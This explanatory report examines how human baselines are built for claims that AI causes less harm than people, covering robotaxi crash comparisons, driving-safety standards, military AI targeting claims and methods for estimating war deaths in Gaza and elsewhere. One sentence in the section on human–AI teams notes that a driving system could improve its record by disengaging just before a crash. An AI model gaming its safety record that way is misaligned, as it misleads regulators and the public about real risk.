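# Human baselines for claims that AI causes less harm than people, when the human record is disputed

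## What a claim that AI does less harm than people compares

A human baseline is a figure for the harm that people cause at some task. Developers, regulators and armed forces compare an AI system's record with this figure to argue that handing the task to software would reduce crashes or civilian deaths. The AI's figure usually gets the attention, but the human one is often harder to obtain because drivers, doctors and soldiers rarely record their own mistakes in full.

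The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied Waymo's driverless taxis. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reports that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The human crash rate covers about 222 billion miles and counts only the sort of crash that people typically report to the police. Around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS. The 68% figure depends on these details of the human baseline, but few people who hear the figure hear about them.

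The military claim is less specific. In May 2026 a member of Congress asked Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whether his office looked at risks to civilians when it evaluated AI tools for targeting. He answered, in the transcript published as Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, that humans and AI both make mistakes alone, and that combining them should "minimize as much as possible collateral damage on the battlefield". He gave an aim in this answer, but no count of civilians killed in strikes that AI assisted or in strikes that people planned without it. Earlier in the hearing he said that American forces, supported by an AI-enabled command system, had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, but that figure doesn't measure harm to civilians.

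To supply the missing human figure, the newsletter writer benvanroo assumed in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that 3–5% of human targeting decisions end in a civilian casualty incident, without citing a source. Combined with the writer's guess that a language model would improve accuracy by 5–8%, this gives roughly two to four fewer incidents per thousand decisions. The estimated reduction is proportional to the assumed human rate. If people cause an incident in 1% of decisions, the same improvement prevents less than one per thousand; at 10%, it prevents five to eight. Benvanroo calls the estimate rough and asks for someone to test it, but the claim of "dozens of lives" saved in a campaign the size of the Iran strikes depends on a baseline that nobody can check.

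### The parts of the comparison

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, strikes carried out or patients seen. Without it, a count of harms can't become a rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* points out that researchers cannot calculate meaningful crash rates for most robotaxi companies because the companies do not disclose their mileage. Military exposure is even harder to measure. Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applies AI to drone footage and other surveillance, aided American strikes in Iraq and Syria, but the number of those strikes remains classified, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*. The military itself may not be able to produce the number. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian harm, reported that a military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used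 AI in specific airstrikes.

The *harm rate* is harms divided by exposure. Six injuries in two million miles is a rate of three per million miles. The *rate ratio* is the AI system's harm rate divided by the human harm rate. If the AI causes three injuries per million miles and people cause four, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the AI does less harm. Waymo's 68% reduction is a rate ratio of 0.32.

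Total harm can rise even when the rate of harm falls. If AI cuts civilian deaths per strike by a fifth and commanders then order twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 60%. benvanroo concedes this and proposes measuring the rate and the volume together.

A *confounder* is something other than the use of AI that differs between the two sides of the comparison and affects harm. For example, Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, shortly after the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. Death totals from before and after that month therefore can't alone separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the looser rules.

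The *capture fraction* is the share of real harms that a recording system registers. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, as IIHS says of human drivers, the capture fraction for those crashes is about 0.67. It can fall close to zero. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no mechanism for handling such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). A count that depended on reports to the command would have stayed low however many civilians were harmed.

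### What missing records do to the ratio

Nobody observes the true harm rate. What a researcher has is the recorded rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the capture fraction. Dividing the AI's recorded rate by the human recorded rate therefore gives:

observed ratio = true ratio × (AI capture fraction ÷ human capture fraction)

The table works this through with invented numbers, for an AI system and a group of people who each carry out 1,000 tasks.

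| Recording | Human harms, real / recorded | AI harms, real / recorded | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of human harm goes unrecorded | 20 / 10 | 16 / 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% of AI harm goes unrecorded | 20 / 20 | 30 / 12 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Half goes unrecorded on both sides | 20 / 10 | 16 / 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the top row, the AI actually does 20% less harm than people but appears to do 60% more. Driverless cars are prone to this error because their operators log minor scrapes that a private driver would forget. The middle row shows the opposite error, where an AI system that does 50% more harm than people appears 40% safer. This could happen without anyone lying if an operator controls both the system and the records of what it does.

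If the records miss the same share of AI harm and human harm, the ratio between the two is correct. This is the best reason for counting both with one method, even a poor one. The difference between the two counts is too small, though. In the bottom row, the AI prevents four harms but the records show only two, so anyone who wants the number of lives saved still needs to know what share of harms the records miss.

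The share of harms that gets reported (the capture fraction) also varies with severity. According to IIHS's figures, people report about half of all crashes but two-thirds of those with injuries. If a company reports every crash, the uncorrected ratio of its crash rate to the human rate would be about 2 times its true value for all crashes and 1.5 times for injury crashes. A capture fraction estimated for one kind of harm therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

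The formula works only if every recorded harm is real and correctly attributed, and neither is safe to assume. IIHS discarded about a quarter of the crash reports that automated-vehicle companies had filed, because some were duplicates and others described events off public roads or no real crash at all. Misattribution distorts the comparison more, because it lowers one count and raises the other. Suppose people cause 20 deaths and the AI causes 30, and recorders find all 50 but attribute ten of the AI's deaths to human strikes. The record then shows 30 deaths caused by people and 20 by the AI, so with equal exposure the ratio of AI to human harm appears to be 0.67 when it is really 1.5. A military that can't tell which of its strikes used AI has no way to guard against this error.

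### Sampling error, bias and disagreement

A published rate ratio usually comes with a *confidence interval*, the range of values compatible with the data after allowing only for sampling error. Crashes are partly luck, so a fleet with 16 recorded crashes might have had 12 or 21 if it had driven the same miles again. At the usual 95% level, 16 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 9 to 26. With 1,600 crashes over a hundred times the distance, the interval narrows to roughly 1,520 to 1,680, or 5% either way.

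Suppose the recording system missed half the crashes in both cases. The real numbers are then around 32 and 3,200, and the second interval, though narrow, is far from the true number. The calculation accounts for chance variation in the recorded count but not for crashes that were never recorded, so more data of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting the error.

Researchers can correct for a bias if they know its size. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, a researcher multiplies the recorded number by 1.5. If the unreported share could be anywhere from 25% to 40%, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.33 to 1.67, and a careful analyst widens the final range to match. The standard interval doesn't include this uncertainty unless someone chooses to add it and has an estimate of the missing share.

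Disagreement about what should count is a different problem, because there may be no missing quantity to estimate. The resulting figures can differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American operations there since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the American military's figure is 5. Airwars includes locally reported deaths from declared or likely American actions if it judged the reporting fair or the military had confirmed the harm. The military includes only deaths it has confirmed itself. Neither figure comes from a random sample, so a confidence interval would be meaningless. On Airwars' evidence, the military has counted about 5% of the deaths at best. By the military's standard of proof, most of the deaths in Airwars' count have not been established as civilian deaths caused by American forces. An average of the two figures would fit neither side's criteria,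 and neither side would believe it.

That gap alone could make AI appear to reduce harm. Suppose an analyst used the military's count for AI-assisted strikes and Airwars' count for the rest. If the two sets of strikes were equally numerous and equally deadly, and the two counts differed as much as they do for Somalia, AI would appear to have cut civilian deaths by about 95%.

A baseline is contested when informed parties disagree about it by more than the stated statistical error of any one estimate. If a single survey puts deaths at 3,000, with an interval from 1,500 to 4,500, and everyone accepts the method, the baseline is uncertain but not contested, and a bigger survey would narrow the interval. If one team reports 1,000, give or take 100, and another reports 3,000, give or take 200, the baseline is contested, and bigger samples would only make each team surer of its own figure. Resolving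 the disagreement then depends on finding out why the methods diverge or getting the parties to agree on what they are counting.

### Records of harm and tests of people

All the baselines so far come, at least purportedly, from records of real harm. The other way to get a baseline is to give people the task under controlled conditions and count their errors. GPQA, for example, is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, which experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. An AI developer can compare a model's score with that 65%.

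Tests remove several of the difficulties above. The examiner knows the exposure, which is the number of questions or cases, and sees every error on both sides, so the capture fractions are equal. The examiner can also give people and the machine the same material, which removes many confounders. The weakness of tests is that their results may not hold outside the test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. They judge that a high GPQA score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but gives little support to the claim that it reasons like a graduate. Their brief focuses on capability, but they intend the method for claims about risk as well.

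In his written testimony for the May hearing, Stanley (2026) said that the best AI gets through large bodies of data faster than a lone analyst and, in many cases, with fewer mistakes. A test with a set of images and some analysts could settle that, but it would only measure accuracy at sifting data. To conclude that military AI reduces civilian deaths, one must also assume, among other things, that misread data is what gets civilians killed and that commanders don't use the time saved for more strikes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. benvanroo suggests a test that would come closer to measuring harm, which is to run old targeting files with and without a language model's help and compare how often each process overlooks the presence of civilians.

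Building any kind of baseline starts with choosing the people, task and harm to compare, because a capture fraction (the share of harm that records include) means nothing until it is clear which harm the records were supposed to capture. The next step is counting, which in war means estimating the number of dead before arguing over who was a civilian and who killed them. Exposure and reporting rules have to match for AI and people, a problem that researchers on driverless cars have taken further than anyone studying war. Where the records are too poor for any of this, testing people directly may be the only option left. The result should show any remaining disagreement as a range of possible ratios. It is worth asking whether AI targeting has spared anyone only after that range has been worked out.

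## Choosing which people, which task and which harm to compare

Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than "an average human driver over the same distance in our operating cities", according to Northeastern University's *Navigating the Risks of Self Driving Tech*. The comparison is limited to average drivers, equal mileage, the same cities and one class of injury. Changing any of these would change the ratio for the same cars. An analyst who chooses them after seeing the results can, even in good faith, pick the combination that makes the AI look safest, so analysts should record their choices before anyone looks at the data.

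### Which people

The average is the easiest comparator to calculate, because it is all the harm divided by all the activity. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* puts the American average for 2024 at 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. That rate covers all drivers, including drunk and speeding ones. Philip Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, attributes 28% of American road deaths to alcohol and other impairment, 26% to speed, 9% to distraction and 2% to drowsiness. He also notes that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between states. If a system had half the death rate of the most dangerous state everywhere it drove, it would still kill 1.7 times as many people per mile in the safest state as human drivers do there.

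A careful and competent person is a stricter comparator, but harder to find in the records. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advise on law reform, jointly suggested in January 2022 that analysts could exclude deaths and injuries caused by unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or drunk drivers. Removing Koopman's impairment share from the 2024 rate lowers it from 1.19 to 0.86. Removing all four of his shares lowers it to 0.42, assuming no death falls into two groups, though many do because drunk drivers also speed. The "careful" rate can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on whom the analyst excludes. Both figures are also too low for the remaining drivers, because the denominator still includes the miles the excluded drivers drove. Analysts can't correct for this fully because nobody records how far people drive drunk.

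For tasks the public never performs, such as reading scans or planning military strikes, the comparator has to be a trained professional. Comparing AI with professionals can make sense for driving too. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless taxis in San Francisco with Uber drivers, who do the same job on the same streets. This choice left them with less data on human driving, as they had to rely on Uber's data for 2020 because Lyft's were only 30% complete.

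Professionals also have tools, and a human baseline can include them. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, told the Law Commissions that the benchmark should be a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance available, switched on. Koopman points out that the average American car is about 12 years old, while new cars come with active safety features. Comparing new robotaxis with the whole fleet therefore credits the driving software with some of the safety a person would gain by buying a newer car. But few people drive cars like the one in Thatcham's benchmark, so it measures the best available alternative and is a poor guide to the harm happening now.

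The last candidate is whoever the AI would actually replace. This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of deployment, but it requires knowing what people would otherwise have done, which crash records don't contain. The person replaced may not be a car driver. Some respondents to the Law Commissions argued that an automated bus should be compared with ordinary buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

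### One system, three verdicts

In an invented example, careful drivers cover 80% of the miles in a city and have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Impaired and reckless drivers cover the other 20% and have 4 per million. The average human rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, and an AI system's rate is 0.9.

| People the AI replaces | Their crashes per million miles | Rate ratio | Change in crashes per 100 million miles replaced |
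|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 0.5 | 1.8 | 40 more |
| The average mix | 1.2 | 0.75 | 30 fewer |
| Impaired and reckless drivers | 4.0 | 0.23 | 310 fewer |

The system has 25% fewer crashes than the average driver and 80% more than a careful driver. Whether it reduces crashes in the city depends on whose miles it takes over. If a share *x* of those miles would otherwise have been driven recklessly, the people it replaces have a crash rate of 0.5 + 3.5*x*, which exceeds the system's 0.9 when *x* is above about 11%. The share would probably be higher than that for a taxi service that is busiest when the bars close, but it might not be for a car that sells mainly to cautious retirees.

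### What lawmakers and regulators have chosen for driving

Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed an ethics commission that set an early threshold. Under the second rule in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), licensing an automated driving system is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The rule doesn't specify which human drivers to compare against. Later writers have loosened the threshold slightly. Koopman and Widen gloss it as "no worse than human drivers", which a rate ratio of exactly 1 would satisfy, whereas the commission's wording requires a ratio below 1.

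The Law Commissions offered three options when they consulted on a British standard. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", and five preferred the standard of a driver who does not cause a fault accident. The other 38 proposed variations or something else. The commissions concluded that the choice was political and that ministers should make it.

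Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet in force, requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. The first is to ensure that the safety of authorised vehicles is "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The second is to make road safety in Great Britain better than "it would otherwise be", which means comparing the whole country with and without the vehicles.

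The British government's draft of those principles, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum at safety "equivalent" to that of a careful and competent driver. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are impaired or distracted and people who have the skill but don't always take care. It declined to set a number because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble collecting data. Instead, officials would look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. If a developer does use human data, it should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

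The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, as quoted in the British consultation, require as "a general concept" that the system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) shortened this to "a competent human driver". Omitting "careful" changes the standard, because by the British reasoning many average drivers are competent.

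UN News also expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but UN Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It covers countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Those countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement with its own version of the rules. Under that agreement, each government is supposed to start adopting all or part of the text into national law, and to explain why if it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

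Even then the careful driver will have no fixed crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept of a careful driver. A manufacturer could model a reference driver or list behaviours, and the guidance does not presume that either approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the standard using different hypothetical drivers, which makes it hard to turn a claim of meeting it into a ratio of crash rates without asking the company which driver it used.

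### Whether beating the average is enough

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), argued after the IIHS study of Waymo that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the standard should be "progress, not perfection". Several developers made a similar argument to the Law Commissions and added that a high initial standard delays the benefits. In the invented city, every 100 million miles of delay results in 30 more crashes if the system would replace the average mix.

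Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. In the invented city, that means a rate of 0.12, less than a quarter of the careful driver's. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council asked for a higher level of safety than recent accident data show for the same area and service, because Europe's own targets require roads to get safer.

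The best case against the average, I think, has to do with blame — and the Law Commissions make it.

Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. The Law Commissions warned that if regulators required self-driving cars to be only as safe as the average human driver, a self-driving car could occasionally crash the way a drunk driver does, and the law would treat the crash as an acceptable part of the enterprise instead of sending anyone to prison. Respondents also stressed that the risk is new and that road users haven't agreed to it.

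The argument for comparing AI with the average driver is that people on the road face the average mix of drivers. A pedestrian can't choose to meet only sober drivers, so replacing that mix with the hypothetical system makes the pedestrian safer, whatever anyone thinks about blame. The argument is weaker for a careful driver who becomes a passenger, because that person's rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It fails if the AI mostly replaces careful drivers.

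To test the claim that an AI system causes less harm than people, it should be compared with the mix of people it replaces. The average person is a fair substitute only when that mix is typical. Comparison with a careful person belongs to a separate decision about what conduct a regulator should license. Beating the average driver doesn't show that a system meets the British or UN standard, but a system that falls short of a careful driver may still be saving lives. The same dispute arises over whether to compare AI targeting with real soldiers or idealised ones.

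### AI alone or a person using it

A robotaxi drives itself, but many AI systems advise or assist a person, and the two together can do worse than their separate records suggest. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team less effective, because people struggled to predict what the more complex model would do. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that drivers watch the road less when they have driver assistance. Kulveit and colleagues still want driving systems tested alone as one stage of evaluation, but they also want tests of real people using the system before deployment.

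The analyst also has to decide whether to attribute a harm to the person or the system when control passes between them. Chen and Shladover counted a crash against the automated system if it had disengaged right before impact. Without such a rule, a system could improve its record by disengaging just before a crash. The British draft principles leave the handover to other parts of the regulations. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules cover only systems that drive themselves at least some of the time, and separate instruments cover driver assistance.

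The Pentagon's claim is about humans and AI working as a team, so the matching baseline is a team of people using their existing software. Testing the AI alone would not show whether the claim is true.

### Harm per task and total harm

When AI makes a task cheaper, people often do more of it. Total harm rises if exposure grows by more than a factor of 1 divided by the rate ratio. That means growth of more than a third at a ratio of 0.75, or to more than about three times the original mileage at Waymo's 0.32.

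Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles do. If this meant 15% more miles for every trip, the ratio per trip would rise from 0.32 to about 0.37 (0.32 × 1.15), still far too low to reverse the result. The article's point about public transport is stronger. By the figure it quotes, drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders, so a robotaxi that cut a driver's risk by two-thirds would still expose a former bus passenger to more than three times the risk of the bus.

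The right measure depends on the claim. Harm per task describes how well the system performs, which is enough for a buyer choosing between a human and a machine for a fixed job. A government deciding whether to allow a million new vehicles needs to know the total harm. The Department for Transport expects that vehicles which match careful drivers will improve road safety overall. In the invented city, total harm would stay below its old level until mileage reached 2.4 times what it was before (1.2 ÷ 0.5), assuming the vehicles replace the average mix of drivers.

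### Which harm

Deaths matter most and are the hardest to misclassify, but they are rare. The Law Commissions cite a RAND Corporation calculation that automated cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they had 20% fewer deaths than the American average. Comparing injuries and minor crashes gives a result sooner, but it may differ from the result for deaths.

Comparisons between Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, and human drivers show how much the result depends on the harm and the human data chosen. For its first million driverless miles, Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the primary contributor. Chen and Shladover suspected that the study behind the human figure had counted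 some crashes twice. Their own comparison used crashes reported by Uber and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for human drivers, but it covered too few miles to be conclusive.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single harm by adding up harms weighted by severity, but someone must set the weights. Suppose people cause one death and 100 injuries at some task, and an AI system causes two deaths and 60 injuries. If a death counts as ten injuries, the AI does less harm, with a total of 80 against 110. If a death counts as 100 injuries, the AI does more harm, with a total of 260 against 200. The AI does less harm only when a death counts as fewer than 40 injuries, and reporting that threshold lets readers apply their own weights.

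A total can also hide who gets hurt. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured, against 575 car occupants, so a system that protected its passengers at the expense of everyone else could do a lot of harm there. Waymo's figures suggest its system doesn't do this, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, according to the Department for Transport. The department's draft would rule out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but cyclists, riders and pedestrians told the Law Commissions they wanted no increase at all. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* similarly argues that net statistical safety is too abstract to deal with concentrated risks.

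Crash and casualty counts leave out some harms. Streetsblog USA lists robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles, passing school buses and parking in bike lanes. If a patient dies because an ambulance couldn't get through, the death appears in hospital records but not in a crash database. Casualty counts can similarly miss people who fall ill weeks after a strike destroys their water supply. If analysts can't include such harms in the ratio, they can still count the incidents separately for both the AI and people, since human drivers block ambulances too.

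## Counting the dead: how war casualty estimates are made and why they differ

Analysts are less likely to misclassify a death than an injury, but in a war they may never learn that the death happened. After a car crash there is a damaged vehicle, an insurer and often a police report, whereas an airstrike can kill everyone who knew who was in the building. Researchers use four main methods to estimate a war's death toll, and each misses different deaths. In Gaza, a survey gave a figure about 50% higher than the official count. For Iraq between 2003 and 2006, the highest estimate is more than twelve times the lowest. Even when the total is accurate, researchers need other evidence to determine which of the dead were civilians and who killed them.

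### Casualty recording

Casualty recording means documenting deaths one by one or incident by incident. Recorders search local news, social media, hospital statements and witness accounts. They group reports of the same event, remove duplicates and grade the evidence for each death. The result is a list of names or incidents that anyone can check.

Casualty recorders can only count deaths that somebody has reported. A bomb in a crowded market produces dozens of reports, while a shooting in a village or a strike during an internet blackout may produce none. The recorded count is therefore usually a minimum, although false reports and deaths counted twice can inflate it. The list of recorded deaths alone can't show how many are missing.

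Comparing a list of the dead with another list gives some idea of how many deaths it misses. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* describes how the group compared the names it had found in open sources in Gaza with official lists of the dead in July 2024. Spagat (2025), an economist who studies war deaths, points to hundreds of violent deaths that left evidence on social media but never reached the official lists.

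### Hospital and ministry registers

A register is an official list of the dead. Hospitals note the name, identity number, age and sex of each body that reaches a morgue, and a ministry combines the records. A good register comes close to a full count in peacetime, but in war it misses people under collapsed buildings and people whose relatives bury them near home.

Gaza's Ministry of Health, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, had a strong system for registering deaths before the war, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. After that system broke down, the ministry opened an online form in January 2024 for relatives to report deaths. Francesco Checchi, an epidemiologist who has helped estimate the toll, told the newspaper that deaths still go uncounted when a strike kills a whole family and leaves nobody to report them.

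The ministry's totals have also included unidentified bodies. *Counting the dead in Gaza* (Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, 2024) puts these at 30% of the 35,091 deaths reported by May 2024. Nobody can check an unidentified body against other records. Spagat says the quality of the lists dipped from late 2023 through much of 2024, but considers the later lists credible, though incomplete.

Israel has questioned the figures because Hamas controls the ministry. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in 2025 that the ministry's data can't be credible because the ministry is a political body. He also said it didn't count the bodies arriving at morgues and accepted families' reports without enough investigation. Spagat replied that the ministry builds its list mainly from morgue records. He said it checks other reports so strictly that it removed hundreds of children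 from the list despite strong evidence on social media that they had died violently. He also noted that Israel could check the list itself, because the ministry publishes names and identity numbers and Israel holds Gaza's population registry.

Ayyub (2026), in *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says*, reports that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate. The army later said this did not reflect official data. The briefing is therefore weak evidence either way, and there has been a better test of the ministry's list.

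The medical charity MSF (2025) asked its Palestinian staff in Gaza about deaths in their families and looked for the dead in the ministry's database by identity number, name and birth date. It found most of the violent deaths and none of the non-violent ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that the ministry pads its list with natural deaths. But the families of medical staff have closer ties to hospitals than most people do, so the ministry probably missed a smaller share of their deaths than of other people's.

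### Household mortality surveys

A household mortality survey can find deaths that nobody has reported. Interviewers visit a random sample of homes, ask who lived together on a date before the war, and record whether each person is now alive, dead or missing. Statisticians then give each person in the sample a weight, the number of people in the population he or she represents, and add up the weights of the dead to estimate the death toll.

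If a survey of 10,000 people represents a population of one million, each person surveyed stands for 100 people on average, and 50 recorded deaths imply about 5,000. Each death recorded by mistake adds about 100 to the estimate, so small errors in the field have large effects. Surveys miss households in which everyone died. Their estimates can also be too low if interviewers can't reach the worst-hit places, or too high if they visit too many of them.

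*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a survey, carried out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers from a Palestinian research centre spoke to one adult in each of 2,000 households about the 9,729 people who had lived in them on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began. They recorded 393 violent deaths. The estimate for all of Gaza is 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 63,600 to 86,800.

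The interviewers could work in only two of Gaza's five governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah. Fighting and Israeli restrictions had closed off Northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, but most people from those places had fled to the two that were open. The researchers therefore selected 200 small areas: 70 ordinary neighbourhoods, 41 blocks of shelters such as schools, and 89 blocks of tents. In each shelter or tent block, the interviewers spoke only to families from a single closed governorate. Spagat says they numbered the tents from 1 to 100, drew a number from 1 to 10 and visited every tenth tent, starting with that one. Only 58 of the 2,058 households they approached refused.

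Between 449,000 and 494,000 people, about a fifth of Gaza's prewar population, were still in the closed areas, and the survey used people who had fled to represent them. The researchers calculate that if death rates were higher among those who stayed, the estimate could rise by 7–27%, to between about 80,500 and 95,500. The survey also left out people from Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah who had moved into shelters, whose families had probably lost more members than families still at home.

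The death estimate depends heavily on how the sample is weighted. The five governorates had about 2.1 million people, so with equal weights each person in the sample represents about 216 people, and 393 deaths become roughly 85,000 (the survey's own equal-weight estimate was 85,200). But the sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers adjusted the weights by a procedure called raking. If men are 55% of a sample and 50% of the population, raking multiplies each man's weight by 50/55 and each woman's by 50/45. It then does the same for household size, which slightly upsets the balance of men and women, and repeats the cycle until both match the population. The survey adjusted for age and sex, household size, governorate of origin and type of dwelling. Raking lowered the estimate to 75,200, or about 191 deaths for each one recorded.

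The interval is wider than it would be if the 393 deaths had been independent events. The standard error would then have been about 5% of the estimate. It was almost 8%, partly because one strike often kills several relatives or neighbours, and a sample that happens to include them picks up many deaths at once.

Respondents also listed 62 people as missing, which scales up to about 12,200. Some may be dead, and others may be in detention or unable to contact their families. With no evidence of how many were in each group, the estimate treats them all as alive. Counting them all as dead would raise the toll to about 87,400.

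The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, about 8,540 more than expected without a war. Khatib and colleagues suggested in 2024 that up to 186,000 deaths or more could be attributable to the war, assuming four indirect deaths for each direct one. The survey contradicts that ratio for the first 15 months. It can't rule out the ratio for the whole war, because the 2024 figure included deaths still to come and conditions worsened after the interviews. Famine was declared in Gaza City in August 2025.

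### The dispute over the Gaza survey

DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst, criticised the survey in a letter to the journal that published it. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims* reports their observation that one interviewing team covered 8% of the sample but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. In The Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin added that this team's households averaged 3.7 people and a second team's 2.8, compared with 5.5 in Gaza as a whole. In one place the first team found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. Excluding both teams' data, he wrote, lowers the estimate by more than a fifth and brings the gap with the ministry's figure within the margin of error.

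Spagat and colleagues had already published the estimate without the first team's interviews. It was 64,100, with an interval from 54,100 to 74,100, which is still 31% above the ministry's 49,090. They attributed the team's high figure to three areas in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five in heavily attacked places. They also found no discrepancies between the team's supervised and unsupervised interviews.

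If those shelters entered the sample by chance, keeping them was right, because bereaved families are part of the population and the interval allows for an unlucky draw. If the interviewers chose whom to visit, the data should be excluded. The small households are the best evidence that something went wrong in the field, and the explanation about shelters doesn't obviously account for them. Raking can restore the right proportion of large households, but the small households in the sample may still be unlike small households elsewhere.

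The letter also alleges that interviewers kept almost entirely to main roads, according to Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. In a settled city, this could matter a lot if people near main roads were in more danger. It probably matters less here because 130 of the 200 areas were shelters and tents, and where a family pitched its tent has little to do with where its members were when they died.

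DellaPergola and Zlochin also worry about double counting, because many families split up during the war and both halves could report the same death. When DellaPergola raised this in 2025, Spagat replied that the chance of picking both halves out of about 400,000 households was minuscule. That is true, but a death that either half could report still has two chances of entering the sample, so it counts double on average even if interviewers never meet both halves. The surviving members of the original household also get two chances, which cancels the error unless families that split up had lost more people than others. They may well have lost more, but nobody has measured whether they did.

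### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. Biologists developed it to count animals. Researchers have since applied it to killings in Guatemala, Bosnia and Timor-Leste, and presented the results at the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019).

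Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 names are on both. The first list includes 300 of the 500 people on the second, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all the dead, then 600 is 60% of the total, and the total is 1,000. In general:

estimated deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

Here the two lists contain 800 different people, so the estimate is that 200 deaths are on neither.

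The formula assumes that the lists draw on the same set of deaths, that each death is equally likely to reach a given list, that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and that researchers match names correctly. If 1,500 people had died, independent lists of 600 and 500 would share about 200 names. If the people compiling the second list copied some names from the first and the overlap rose to 300, the formula would give 1,000, a third too low. If relatives skipped the second list because they knew the first already had the name, the overlap might fall to 150, and the formula would give 2,000, a third too high.

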